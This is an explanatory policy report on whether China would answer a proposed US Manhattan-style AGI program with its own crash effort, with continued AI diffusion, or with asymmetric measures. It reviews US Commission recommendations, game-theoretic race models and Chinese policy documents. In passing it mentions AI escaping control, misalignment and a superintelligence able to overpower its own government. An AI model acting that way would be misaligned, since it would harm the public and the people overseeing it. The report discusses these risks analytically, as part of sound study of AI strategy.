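# Would China match a US AGI megaproject or keep prioritizing AI adoption?

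## The question and the terms it turns on

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises the US Congress, recommended that lawmakers fund a crash program to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most or all cognitive work at least as well as people. The proposal was modeled on the Manhattan Project, the American program that built the atomic bomb during the Second World War. If the United States started such a program, China might start its own, keep spreading AI through its factories, hospitals and offices, or try to weaken the American effort by cheaper means. Most of the published evidence concerns what China is doing now, without an American program to respond to.

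### The recommendation and what became of it

Congress created the U.S.-China Commission in 2000, around the time it was debating China's entry into the World Trade Organization, to monitor both China and the executive branch, as commissioner Michael Kuiken explained in ChinaTalk's *The China Commission's Report*. The commission can propose laws but not make them, and a news report in ThePrint noted its reputation for hawkish proposals. All 12 commissioners approved its *2024 Report to Congress*, which made 32 recommendations. They listed the AGI program first among the ten they considered most important.

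The commissioners called for a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI and proposed two measures to support it. Congress would give the executive branch broad authority and funding for multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-center companies. The secretary of defense would give AI supplies a "DX" rating, the top grade in a system that requires suppliers to fill the government's most urgent orders first. The commissioners did not specify a budget, a deadline or an agency to run the program.

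Congress had not created the program by December 2026. A month after the recommendation, Katzke and Futerman (2024) judged in *The Manhattan Trap* that the idea had not yet influenced American military or industrial policy much. The dominant view in Washington, they wrote, was that the country should keep a general technological lead over China, which need not involve a race to one decisive system. Kuiken and his fellow commissioner Randall Schriver were still discussing the proposal with Axios (2025) that February, but the commission's priorities then shifted. In November 2025 its top request was a new federal entity for economic statecraft, according to ANI's *US-China Commission flags 10 urgent recommendations for US Congress*. The technology initiative it wanted Congress to fund was for quantum, according to Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative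 to beat China* (2025).

The U.S.-China Commission's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) has a chapter on China's bid to control AI technology from chips to finished models. The report's AI proposals, as summarized in Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026), are defensive and do not include an AGI program. They are independent security reviews of Chinese models in sensitive uses and a rule requiring exporters of advanced AI chips to certify that sales to China do not crowd out American needs.

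The White House is part of the explanation. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, several of President Trump's AI officials rejected the premise that AGI was near, and one of them, Sriram Krishnan, called the idea "a distraction". They wanted the world to run on American technology, and a race to AGI had little place in that plan. The administration started a large AI effort, the Genesis Mission, but *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* (Stan, 2026) described it as a program that uses AI to speed up science, with no aim of building AGI. In Congress, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed in September 2026 to ban superintelligence permanently and to pause the most advanced AI development until new federal rules exist. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) described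 the bill as unlikely to pass in Congress, which Republicans controlled that autumn.

The US AGI megaproject is still hypothetical, so any forecast of China's response is conditional on the US starting one.

### Terms

The commission's definition of AGI combines two thresholds. It covers systems that are "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive ..." and would also "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". Software that matched an ordinary accountant, translator and programmer at their work could meet the first threshold but fall far short of the second. The second is close to superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks.

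The difference between AGI and superintelligence affects how China might respond. Katzke and Futerman point out that a state might gain its advantage from AGI by spreading it through its economy, regardless of who developed it first. Superintelligence could give its first owner a decisive military advantage, but only if capability jumped very fast and the system could defeat an enemy's nuclear deterrent. Chinese planners could therefore accept getting the technology later than the US if they expected a very good tool, but not if they expected superintelligence to emerge abruptly.

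English translations often render the Chinese phrase *tongyong rengong zhineng* as "artificial general intelligence", which adds to the confusion. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a working paper for the same commission, explains that Chinese documents use the phrase for broadly capable AI, with goals such as higher manufacturing productivity, and do not equate such systems with human intelligence. Official Chinese use of the phrase is therefore weak evidence that officials want what the American commissioners wanted.

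In this report, an AGI megaproject is a government-led, centrally funded crash program whose declared aim is to build AGI or superintelligence first. Private spending does not qualify, however large, and neither does a government science program that merely uses AI.

Compute means the chips and computing time used to train and run AI models. Engineers measure it in arithmetic operations. Luong lists about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations for training Grok 4, a 2025 model from the American company xAI. Compute is what economists call a rival good, because a chip used for a month to train one enormous model can't be used to answer queries from hospitals during that month.

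Training produces a set of weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model processes information. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights so that anyone can download and run it, while the developer of a closed model keeps the weights private and sells access. Many people call open-weight models "open source", but the developer of a fully open-source model would also release the code and training data.

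Diffusion is the spread of a technology into everyday use across an economy. It is distinct from invention, and a country can be excellent at one but mediocre at the other.

The whole-nation system (*juguo tizhi*) is China's practice of concentrating state, military, academic and company resources on one national goal. It is the obvious way for China to run a crash program, but it can go unused in a given industry for years. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Graylin, who spent decades in the technology business in China, describes Chinese AI companies as fierce commercial rivals that the state does not run as a unit. He adds that the state can still redirect them when it sees critical national interests at stake, and cites recent official pressure on leading labs to adapt their models to Chinese-made chips before release.

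### What would count as each response

A matching program would be a Chinese state program that concentrates money, chips and researchers on the same aim as the American one. The best sign of one would be a change in who controls the compute. Transformer treats state centralization of compute as a necessary condition for a serious government AGI effort, and in 2026 it reported no concerted move toward it. Beijing would have to take chips from companies such as Alibaba and Tencent, or reserve newly made ones, and give them to one laboratory or a small consortium. Outsiders might also notice a new body under the top leadership responsible for AGI, transfers of senior researchers, or labs that suddenly stop publishing their work.

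Speeches, a chief executive's ambition to build AGI, or another subsidy for data centers would not be enough to show that China was matching a US megaproject. A data center can serve factories as easily as a giant training run. Beijing might also try to hide a matching program. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would probably be too large to keep secret, so the absence of visible signs is some evidence against one. But officials could still hide the purpose of a publicly known computing cluster.

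Under continued diffusion, China would keep pursuing adoption targets under the AI+ initiative of August 2025, providing cheap computing to smaller firms, and supporting robots and factory software. A large spending increase would not by itself mean that China had matched a US megaproject. If Beijing doubled its AI budget a month after Washington announced one, but spent the new money on hospital software and humanoid robots, it would have reacted, perhaps strongly, without matching the project.

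An asymmetric response would offset the American program without copying it. The cheapest form is probably fast following, in which China lets the United States pay for a breakthrough and then reproduces it through published research, stolen files or distillation (training one model on the outputs of another). Beijing could also restrict exports of materials that American chipmakers need, or press for international limits on what the project may build. Katzke and Futerman also consider the possibility that a nuclear power that expected superintelligence to neutralize its nuclear deterrent might attack data centers and chip plants before the system was ready, using cyber weapons or a limited military strike.

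To count any of this as a response to a megaproject, we would want its timing, target or official explanation to link it to the project. Americans have complained about Chinese industrial espionage for decades, so the usual level of espionage would be little evidence of a response.

Beijing can combine these responses, and open-weight models already show how they overlap. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded that China deliberately distributes such models, backed by state policy and capital, to make other countries dependent on its technology. If that is right, a single release serves diffusion at home and works as an asymmetric measure abroad. Graylin disagrees about the motive. He argues that Alibaba opened its models to sell cloud services, DeepSeek to attract researchers and MiniMax to build a developer community, and that their global reach resulted from commercial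 competition.

The two accounts can both be partly true, because companies can act for their own reasons while officials encourage them. But the disagreement still matters for prediction. Firms that publish their models for profit may stop when something else becomes more profitable, and a government that wanted to keep its best model secret would first have to make these firms stop publishing.

A matching program would compete with hospitals and factories for scarce chips, while espionage and, for the most part, export restrictions would not. Combining diffusion with asymmetric measures such as these would therefore require fewer sacrifices than combining it with a full crash program, which is a reason to take the first combination seriously as Beijing's default.

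### Present priority and conditional response

Commentary often confuses what Beijing prioritizes today with what it would do after an American crash program began. Today's evidence bears on how likely a Chinese program is while no American one exists, but the policy debate is about how likely a Chinese program would be if there were an American one.

Several specialists agree that AGI is not China's present priority. Chan (2026), in *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan*, told a House committee that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for AGI and want to use AI as a general-purpose technology across many sectors. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke wrote in The Wire China in 2025 that China was "not presently racing towards AGI", a claim limited to the time of writing, and saw no sign of a major investment in a Manhattan-type project. The later Transformer article agrees, but it quotes Chan and draws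 on a paper that its author wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh, so the three pieces are closer to one body of expert opinion than to three independent findings.

Chan's own testimony gives an example of a priority changing under pressure. In 2014, China set out to lead the world in semiconductors by 2030. The first Trump administration then cut the Chinese company Huawei off from TSMC, the Taiwanese firm that made its chips, and blocked China from buying the most advanced chipmaking machines. The Biden administration added controls on AI chips and chipmaking tools in 2022 and 2023. By Chan's account, these measures shocked the Party-state and turned an ambitious industrial policy into an accelerated, whole-of-nation push for a nearly complete domestic supply chain. He calls this push "Manhattan Project-like". It would have been wrong to conclude from the earlier policy that Beijing would never mount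 such an effort.

This shows that China might pursue an AGI program if provoked, even if it is not pursuing one now. It does not show that China would match an American program. The controls took away things that Chinese companies were buying, so the natural response was to make them at home. An American AGI project would not, by itself, take anything away. The chip effort also built on an existing national goal, and according to the accounts above, AGI is not a national goal.

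The reason China prioritizes adoption today would be a better guide, but specialists are less sure of it. Luong leaves open whether China's approach reflects a real strategic preference or an adaptation to necessity. If the main obstacle is a shortage of advanced chips, an American crash program would give Beijing a stronger motive to build AGI but no more chips, which points toward asymmetric measures. Perhaps the obstacle is instead disbelief: Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke report that most of China's influential policy advisers doubt AGI is imminent. Those advisers might change their minds if the US government launched a Manhattan Project for AGI, or they might conclude that Washington was acting irrationally. A preference for adoption on economic grounds would be the hardest to change, since China would still have slow growth and an aging population. Even then, Beijing could add a security program.

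American companies already spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on AI, and several of them state AGI as their goal. Specialists who looked for a matching Chinese program did not find one, so China has kept to its present course despite a very large private American effort. A megaproject would make AGI an official US government goal and give the project's supplies a Pentagon priority rating, and nobody has observed how Beijing reacts to that.

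### Why both sides of the American debate need the answer

Katzke and Futerman reconstruct the case for a megaproject this way. The United States could not tolerate a decisive military disadvantage against a rival that built superintelligence first, so it must build superintelligence before any rival does. This argument weakens if China is not racing. A supporter might still want the project as insurance in case China starts late, or because government control would make the technology safer from theft.

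Claims that China has already started an AGI megaproject deserve some suspicion, given their history. Transformer reports that in 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officers that China had already started an "AGI Manhattan Project", and asked for billions of dollars in public money so OpenAI could keep up. One official later concluded that the claim was "just being used as a sales pitch".

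Opponents of a megaproject rely on the conditional question of whether an American project would make China race. If it would, the project creates the rival that its backers set out to beat. Katzke and Futerman describe such a world, in which states prefer mutual restraint and race only if they believe that others will. But the objection also requires that American restraint would keep China from racing. If Beijing would launch a crash program anyway once a private American lab came close to AGI, dropping the government project would do little more than delay China's program.

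The worst scenario for the megaproject is that China is not racing now but would if provoked. If China is already racing, the argument that the project would provoke it is weaker, because there is less restraint to lose. If China would keep prioritizing adoption whatever the US did, the project would have no competitor to beat, and also less danger of creating one. Even then, China could still steal the finished model or attack the data center that trains it.

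## What models of rivalry predict

Whether an American AGI project would push China to build its own depends partly on incentives, which researchers have described in several mathematical models. Most use game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. These models can show what Chinese leaders would have to believe for a matching program to make sense, but not what they actually believe.

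### Two countries, two speeds

The simplest model comes from RAND, an American research organization. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) describe two countries that choose simultaneously between a baseline strategy and an accelerated one, which means going faster by putting less effort into reducing risk. The country that develops AGI first receives a payoff A. The other receives B, which includes its gains from adopting the winner's technology. If either country accelerates, both lose c because of the added danger of misuse, war or an AGI that nobody controls.

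When both countries choose the same strategy, each has a 50% chance of being first. When only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x, which lies somewhere between 0 and 0.5. Accelerating against a baseline rival therefore brings an expected gain of (0.5 − x)(A − B) and costs c. Each country accelerates, whatever it expects the other to do, if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

Suppose A = 100, B = 40, x = 0.3 and c = 6. The left side is 0.2 × 60 = 12, twice the cost. In each cell below, the first number is the American payoff and the second is the Chinese payoff.

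| | China: baseline | China: accelerated |
|---|---|---|
| US: baseline | 70, 70 | 52, 76 |
| US: accelerated | 76, 52 | 64, 64 |

Each country does better by accelerating, whatever the other does, so both end up with 64 when mutual restraint would have given them 70. This is a prisoner's dilemma. If c is 20 instead, accelerating alone brings 62, less than the 70 from mutual restraint. Each country then does best by matching what it expects the other to do, so mutual restraint and mutual acceleration are both stable. Abraham and colleagues call this a coordination game.

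In both versions, China's best reply to an accelerating America is to accelerate. China gains 12 by doing so whether c is 6 or 2,000, because the Americans have already imposed that cost on everybody.

That conclusion depends on two assumptions that favor matching. The first is that a second accelerating country adds no further danger, which Abraham and colleagues list among the assumptions that could change their results. If a Chinese crash program raised the shared cost by 15, China would lose 3 on balance by matching. The second is that acceleration uses no money, chips or engineers, which fits China poorly because it is short of advanced chips.

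Baseline development also differs somewhat from a diffusion policy, since a baseline country is still working toward AGI. The model's payoffs combine the rewards from building AGI with those from spreading it.

### If AGI may be years away

A second version of the RAND model includes what a country gives up by racing. The game now runs over many rounds, which we can think of as years. Each year, AGI has a probability p of not arriving, in which case the countries collect interim returns from the AI they already have. Each country gets C if both stay at baseline and D if both accelerate. If only one accelerates, it gets F and the other gets E.

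Suppose the United States is accelerating and China is deciding what to do. If AGI arrives this year, accelerating is worth 12 to China, as before. If it doesn't arrive, accelerating costs China E − D. Staying at baseline is the better choice when

p(E − D) > (1 − p)(0.5 − x)(A − B).

Suppose a country's interim return is 8 at baseline and 5 if it accelerates, because a crash program takes chips and engineers away from factories and hospitals. China should then accelerate only if the chance of AGI arriving in a given year exceeds the break-even point of 20%.

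Abraham and colleagues assume both countries have the same beliefs. Suppose instead that American officials put this year's chance at 50% and Chinese officials at 5%. Against an accelerating China, the Americans' expected gain from racing is 0.5 × 12 = 6 and their expected loss is 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. Racing is still their better choice if China stays at baseline. China's expected gain from racing is 0.05 × 12 = 0.6 and its expected loss is 0.95 × 3 = 2.85, so it stays at baseline even though its officials are certain the Americans are racing.

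The break-even belief changes a lot if we change the other numbers. A country that is behind may gain less from accelerating. If accelerating would raise China's chance of being first only from 10% to 20%, the break-even belief rises from 20% to 33%. If China instead keeps its original odds but can copy the winner so cheaply that coming second is worth 90, the break-even belief rises from 20% to 60%.

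The yearly chance of AGI needed to justify a crash program could also fall to just under 5% if Chinese leaders valued second place at −200, as they might if they thought the loser would be at the winner's mercy. (The RAND model itself requires B to be positive.) So a Chinese official who thinks AGI is unlikely could still favor matching if he also thinks losing would be ruinous. Much of the disagreement about China's response is about how likely AGI is soon and how damaging it would be to come second.

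### The project as a signal

An American megaproject could affect Chinese behavior by changing the first of those quantities. Chinese officials would see the US government, which has privileged access to the leading laboratories, commit a great deal of money and authority to AGI. They might reasonably conclude that it had information they lacked.

How far China's leaders should revise their view depends on how likely Washington would have been to launch the project even if AGI were not close. Suppose "close" means a 50% chance that AGI arrives this year, compared with 5% otherwise, and they put the probability that it is close at 10%. Their overall estimate for the year is then 9.5%, well below the 20% at which matching becomes worthwhile. If they think Washington is ten times as likely to announce the project when AGI is close, the announcement should raise that probability from 10% to 53%.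 Their estimate for the year then rises to 29%, which is high enough that they should match.

If they think the announcement is only twice as likely in that world, because presidents also start grand projects to please voters and contractors, their estimate rises to 13% and they should carry on as before. American companies have already asked for public money by citing a supposed Chinese AGI program, so a skeptical reader in Beijing has grounds for interpreting the announcement this way. Chinese intelligence about the project's results would probably be more persuasive than its budget.

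The project could also change how Chinese leaders value second place. If American officials described AGI as a route to lasting military dominance, those leaders might decide that second place would be worth less than they had thought. That would raise the pressure to respond even if their AGI timelines stayed the same. This effect could matter more than the first, given how far the break-even point fell in the example when coming second meant ruin.

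Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, make a related argument without a formal model. They do not think China is obviously racing toward superintelligence, but they warn that it may feel compelled to if the belief in a race becomes widespread. On this view, talk of a race could help push China into one before any US megaproject exists. They also observe that Washington has repeatedly loosened its controls on powerful chips, for example by letting Nvidia sell its H200 to China under certain conditions. A government convinced of an imminent and decisive race would be unlikely to do that, so these decisions weaken the signal that the US is racing.

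### Racing only if the other side races

Katzke and Futerman describe a trust dilemma, in which states race only if they expect others to, much as in the RAND coordination game. They start from the premise used to justify racing, that superintelligence would let its owner defeat any military. If that is true, losing control of it would be catastrophic, rivals would have reason to attack the project, and whoever ran the system could overpower their own government.

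In Katzke and Futerman's illustrative payoffs, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With those numbers, a state should hold back if it sees more than a 1 in 9 chance that its rival will too. Katzke and Futerman therefore think inspections could work even if they were far from perfect, especially since satellites can detect large data centers and insiders can report violations.

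In the repeated RAND game, the two countries can also sustain restraint by agreeing to stay at baseline and threatening to accelerate permanently if either one cheats. The threat works if AGI is likely to be many rounds away and mutual restraint is better for both countries in the meantime than mutual acceleration. Each side must also be able to detect cheating.

An openly declared American megaproject would remove most of this optimism. The chance that the United States is holding back would be close to zero, and with the same payoffs China would get 1 from racing and 0 from restraint. The trust dilemma is therefore the best formal argument for the megaproject's opponents, because it shows how China can be sincerely willing to hold back now and still race later without changing its aims.

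Katzke and Futerman, however, think a country that is behind might steal the American project instead of starting its own. If American security is too good for that, they argue, the rival has more reason to use force. The main exception is a rival close enough to think it has a good chance of winning the race. We should therefore expect a near-equal to start a matching program, while a country far behind has more reason to spy or attack.

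### What being behind changes

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) includes the gap between the two countries in its model. A frontrunner and a laggard each decide whether to race toward superintelligence or pause. A safe win is worth 1, and a safe loss is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. If the winner was racing, there is a 15% chance of a catastrophe that does K in harm to each country. (The paper uses C for this harm, but C already has a meaning in the RAND model.) Another variable, σ, measures uncertainty about what building superintelligence would take.

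These values determine which of four strategic worlds the two countries are in. In Safe Harmony, both pause. In Preemption, both race because each fears the other's victory more than a catastrophe. In Trust, mutual pausing and mutual racing are both stable, as in Katzke and Futerman's dilemma. In Subversion, the leading country pauses and the trailing one races, hoping to overtake it.

In the model's case of well-informed enemies (W = 1 and σ = 0.1), two level countries both race when K is below about 1.6 and both pause when it is above about 8.9. Between those values, they are in the Trust world. If the frontrunner instead has a lead large enough to win 88% of the contests in which both sides choose the same strategy, Preemption ends when K reaches about 1.4, Subversion runs from there to about 3.6, and both countries pause above that.

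These results let the United States choose freely. If it had already committed itself to a megaproject, the relevant question would be when China would pause while the Americans kept racing. The formula is

K ≥ [sW / (1 − s)] × (e<sup>(1 − s)/σ</sup> − 1) × P − 1,

where s is the probability that a racing winner avoids catastrophe (0.85) and P is the frontrunner's 88%. The answer is about 16. China would have to regard a loss of control as 16 times as bad as a safe win is good. The Americans, facing a racing China, would pause at 1.4.

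The difference arises because a laggard can do little to reduce the risk by being cautious. Pausing would cut China's chance of winning from 12% to 3% but reduce the risk of catastrophe only from 15% to 14.6%, because the likely winner would still be racing. If the US paused first, China's threshold would drop from 16 to 3.6.

Taken literally, Roussel and colleagues' model implies that a country that is behind is harder to restrain than one that is ahead. I would not rely heavily on this result, because the model ignores the cost of racing. If a catastrophe is exactly as bad as a safe win is good, racing raises China's expected payoff by about 0.07, or 7% of the value of a safe win. If a crash program cost more than that, counting the uses of AI it displaced, China should stay out. The model also omits the option of pausing work on superintelligence while spreading ordinary AI, which is close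 to the policy that specialists attribute to Beijing.

Roussel and colleagues argue that pausing is becoming more attractive because people increasingly fear a loss of control. Their evidence is mainly American opinion polls, open letters from researchers and the safety institutes created after a British-hosted summit in 2023. This is weak evidence of how Chinese leaders would weigh the risk once an American project had begun.

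### Disrupting the project

Models in which countries choose only their speed naturally predict races and pauses. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) adds sabotage as an option. In its dominant equilibrium, the United States and China sabotage each other, even though both would grow fastest by cooperating.

Root then adds repeated play, the possibility of a preemptive strike and the prospect of "wonder weapons" from AGI breakthroughs, each of which makes the rivalry less stable. Cooperation becomes possible when Root also includes the accumulating risks of misuse, misalignment and proliferation, which could give both governments a reason to limit the spread of AGI. Repeated play encourages restraint in the RAND model by Abraham and colleagues but discourages it in Root's, so a long rivalry would not necessarily lead the two countries to cooperate.

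In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed using the threat of sabotage to deter states from bidding for AI dominance. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state that saw a rival making such a bid could begin with spying and covert cyberattacks on training runs, and could bomb data centers as a last resort. Knowing this, governments should refrain from making the bid.

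The two ideas predict different things about China. Sabotage happens in Root's equilibrium, but if deterrence works as Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang hope, the threat of sabotage prevents the project and little sabotage occurs. An American megaproject that went ahead anyway would mean that deterrence had failed or that Washington did not believe the threat.

Washington might have good reasons to doubt a Chinese threat to attack a US AGI project. Rendall and colleagues doubt that cyberattacks would reliably stop a program, and they find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear power over "ostensibly harmless activity". Policymakers may also dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it is too late to stop it. But Rendall and colleagues do not rule out an attack. American leaders risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and a government might do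 so again if it saw that a rival's AI was improving itself very rapidly.

A Chinese government that doesn't believe in AGI thus has little reason to sabotage an American project or to try to match it. If it came to believe, its choice between the two would depend partly on its capabilities. Sabotage requires access to American systems and a willingness to face retaliation, while matching the project requires enormous amounts of compute. China could also do both, since delaying the American project would give its own more time to catch up.

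In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, RAND's Mazarr favors mutual restraint, assurance and resilience over threats of preventive war. Resilience would matter even without an agreement, because the better China could withstand a rival with superior AI, the less it would lose by coming second and the weaker its case would be for matching the US project or attacking it.

### The case for diffusion

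A country may have reason to stay out of the race even if it takes AGI seriously and could compete. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that national power follows the spread of general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, that improve production in many industries. The country that invents such a technology or dominates the newest industry doesn't necessarily benefit most.

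One of Ding's cases is the rise of the United States before the First World War. Germany led in chemicals, but America had a wider base of mechanical engineers who could spread machine tools and standardized production across industries. In his account, this did more for American power than leadership in any single industry.

Katzke and Futerman draw on Ding's work to qualify their own argument. They write that a state can stay competitive without being at the frontier if AI improves gradually and its benefits cross borders. In that case, China would lose little by not matching an American project. Matching it might even set China back, because the program would take compute away from AI adoption, which on this view makes a country powerful.

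Ding's theory is hard to apply to AGI for two reasons. First, past technologies spread slowly because people had to learn to use them and reorganize their work. An AGI that could do the engineers' job might largely install itself, so the inventor could turn its lead into widespread use in a few years. Second, Ding has also argued that China is weaker at diffusion than at innovation. His theory gives Beijing a reason to try diffusion, but doesn't imply that Beijing would do it better than Washington.

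### When deployment makes up for a lag

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), another RAND study, combines the frontier and diffusion in a single model. The model tracks three gaps between a leader and a follower: the quality of their technology, how intensively they deploy AI, and how much hardware they have. Sytsma asks when an early lead fades and when it compounds until the follower can no longer catch up.

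The gaps are in logarithms, so adding them is the same as multiplying the underlying ratios. If capital adjusts quickly and costs the same in both countries,

income gap = technology gap + deployment gap.

A follower can therefore match the leader's income per person if its lead in deployment is proportionally as large as its lag in technology. Suppose American technology makes every worker, human or artificial, twice as productive as Chinese technology does. China would then need twice as much effective labor per person to match American income. If one AI worker does the work of one human and the United States has one AI worker for each human, China would need three for each human.

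Keeping that position is harder. With plentiful hardware, and after any temporary head start has faded, the gaps change according to

change in technology gap = λ<sub>x</sub> × technology gap + β × deployment gap

change in deployment gap = ρ × technology gap + λ<sub>z</sub> × deployment gap.

Here β is learning from use, and ρ is the tendency of better technology to spread more widely. The deployment term λ<sub>z</sub> is negative because markets fill up and followers imitate. The important term, λ<sub>x</sub>, is negative if rivals copy the leader's advances faster than the leader builds on them, and positive if better AI speeds up AI research enough to widen the gap, as in recursive self-improvement.

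When copying and saturation are stronger than the feedback between quality and use, the gaps between the two countries in both quality and use close, so China has little reason to fear a temporary American lead. When the feedback is stronger, one country pulls further ahead.

Sytsma's simulations never start with the follower ahead in deployment, but the equations imply which country would win in that case. With the report's illustrative settings for a strong deployment feedback loop, China would overcome a twofold American lead in technology if it started with more than twice the American level of deployment. With the settings for an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself, China would need more than five times the American level.

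Even those figures are too favorable to a country that is short of chips, because in Sytsma's equations a hardware shortage can limit the leader's deployment advantage but never the follower's. In practice, a Chinese deployment lead would depend on the chips China can buy or make. The model lets higher income pay for more hardware, but money is of limited help if export controls prevent the purchase.

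In the simulations, the biggest threat to a diffusion strategy is a lag that keeps widening because the leader's AI is doing the research. Among the runs in which the leader reached 100 times the follower's income within 20 years, 96% had a positive λ<sub>x</sub>. Sytsma drew λ<sub>x</sub> from a mostly positive range, between −0.3 and 0.5, so that share is not a forecast. But the pattern makes sense, since adoption can offset a fixed lag much more easily than a growing one.

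Sytsma also tests what happens if the follower intervenes once the leader is five times as rich. The strongest package of measures slows the leader's technical progress, learning from use and hardware growth. It prevents the hundredfold gap in 93% of the runs without self-improvement but only 12% of those with it, though acting earlier helps. If China relied on diffusion, it would therefore have to decide whether to disrupt an American project before it was sure that disruption was necessary. These measures resemble what the United States can do to China's chip supply more than anything China can do in return.

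### What survives without the shared assumptions

China has not matched the private American push for AGI, which partly tests these models. If we treat the companies' effort as national acceleration, the one-shot RAND game wrongly predicts that China would accelerate too, because accelerating is always the best response to an accelerating rival in that game. The repeated game is consistent with China's behavior, since either doubt about AGI or good returns from adoption would be enough to keep China at baseline.

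Beijing may not regard corporate spending as a national effort, in which case a megaproject would be the first real test of how it responds to one. Abraham and colleagues assume that governments direct their companies' choices, which is not fully true of either country. Roussel and colleagues point out that American politicians are also trying to win the next election. A project that the next president might cancel gives China a reason to wait. They expect that a pause would be stable under fewer conditions if more countries were involved, so an understanding between Washington and Beijing may be more fragile than a two-player model implies.

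Differences in belief are a bigger problem for the standard predictions. If Chinese leaders don't share American beliefs about AGI, we can't infer that China will race just because Americans find racing rational. China would still become more likely to match a US megaproject as its leaders came to think that AGI was nearer or that coming second would be worse.

The assumption of a single finish line matters most to the models of matching and sabotage. Roussel and colleagues end the game when one country succeeds, although they acknowledge that the loser might carry on and build its own system. If the loser could do so a year later at modest cost, finishing first would be less of an advantage, and countries would have less incentive to run a crash program or risk a war. Ding's argument is unaffected because it doesn't assume a finish line.

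But coming second can be damaging even when the competition has no end point, as in Sytsma's model. The model produced a hundredfold gap in 2,024 runs, and in 82 of those the AI was not improving itself. In nearly all of the 82, the leader spent its higher income on more hardware, deployed more AI, learned from using it, and grew richer.

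## What Chinese policy documents say about AGI and adoption

In the game-theoretic models, China's best response to an American project depends on how soon its leaders expect AGI and how much they fear coming second. Chinese leaders seldom discuss either in public, so outsiders have to rely on official texts from 2023 to late 2026, which mention AGI occasionally but adoption far more often.

Chinese policy documents differ in authority. The Politburo, the two dozen or so officials at the top of the Communist Party, sets the general direction, and state media publish short summaries of its meetings, known as readouts. The State Council, the government's executive branch, turns that direction into instructions for ministries and provinces. A five-year plan ranks priorities for the whole state. Xi Jinping's speeches can outrank all of these, although a speech to foreign guests also serves diplomatic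 purposes. Articles in Party journals are used to explain or test the official line, and they don't commit anyone to spend money.

### Two Politburo meetings

In April 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the Politburo stressed the "development of artificial general intelligence" and the need for an "innovation ecosystem" around it. China's top leaders had not used the term AGI before, according to a written debate ChinaTalk published in early 2025 between a "Believer" and a "Skeptic" about a Chinese AGI race.

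The Chinese term was *tongyong rengong zhineng*. *Tongyong* can mean either "general" or "general-purpose", so the phrase can refer to a machine that matches people at nearly all cognitive work or to a chatbot that can translate, write code and plan a holiday.

The Skeptic's best evidence for the second meaning is what officials did after the meeting. A couple of months later, an article in *People's Daily*, the Party's main newspaper, referred to the readout and contrasted general-purpose AI with specialized AI. The industry ministry then made *tongyong rengong zhineng* a theme of a funding round, alongside the metaverse and humanoid robots. The round's projects aimed for data centers with 1,024 AI chips by 2025, about 1% the size of the clusters American companies were building.

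The Believer replies that after ChatGPT everybody was talking about AGI, so the Politburo must have discussed it too. That is plausible, but a discussion would not show that the Politburo had started a program. Beijing's city government did take up the stronger idea quickly, promising in May 2023 to explore "new paths toward AGI" through robots and brain-inspired systems, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy*.

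The Politburo returned to AI in April 2025 at a study session, where an outside expert briefs the leaders and Xi then speaks. Xi told his colleagues to "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage". He asked for advances in basic theory and for AI hardware and software that China controls. He also asked for a joint effort by companies, universities and research institutes, led by the companies, and for the use of AI to upgrade traditional industries.

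Jamestown interprets this as a tacit endorsement of AGI, but the remarks it quotes do not contain the Chinese term for AGI, *tongyong rengong zhineng*. Jamestown bases its interpretation on an older official term, "new generation AI", which the government's 2017 AI plan defined broadly enough to include research on general intelligence. By that standard, almost any speech about advanced AI would endorse AGI.

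The choice of Zheng Nanning, a professor at Xi'an Jiaotong University, to give the briefing is more telling. Qian writes in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, an essay for ChinaTalk, that Zheng defines AGI as a machine that senses its physical and social surroundings, acts on them and adjusts to them. Three months after the briefing, Zheng argued that an AI system should take a high-level goal, break it into tasks, act, and use the results to keep refining its own behavior. So the Politburo has probably heard a serious case for AGI from someone who believes in it, though what its members thought of the case is unknown.

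### The AI+ initiative

The fullest statement of Chinese AI policy is the State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), released that August. It is a type of document called "opinions" and is not a law, but the State Council addressed it to every province and ministry, and they are supposed to act on it. Its finance provisions call for more public support and "patient capital" without specifying an amount.

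The initiative covers six areas.

| Area | What the State Council asked for |
|---|---|
| Science and technology | AI models for scientific research, faster discovery, joint work with quantum technology and biomanufacturing |
| Industry | AI in design, testing, production and services; farm drones and robots; companies built around AI from the start |
| Consumption | Connected cars, AI phones and computers, home devices, digital assistants and companions |
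| People's livelihoods | Job training, virtual teachers, assisted diagnosis, care for children and the elderly |
| Governance | City operations, government paperwork, public security, disaster warnings, pollution monitoring |
| Global cooperation | Open-source AI, help for developing countries, a leading role for the United Nations |
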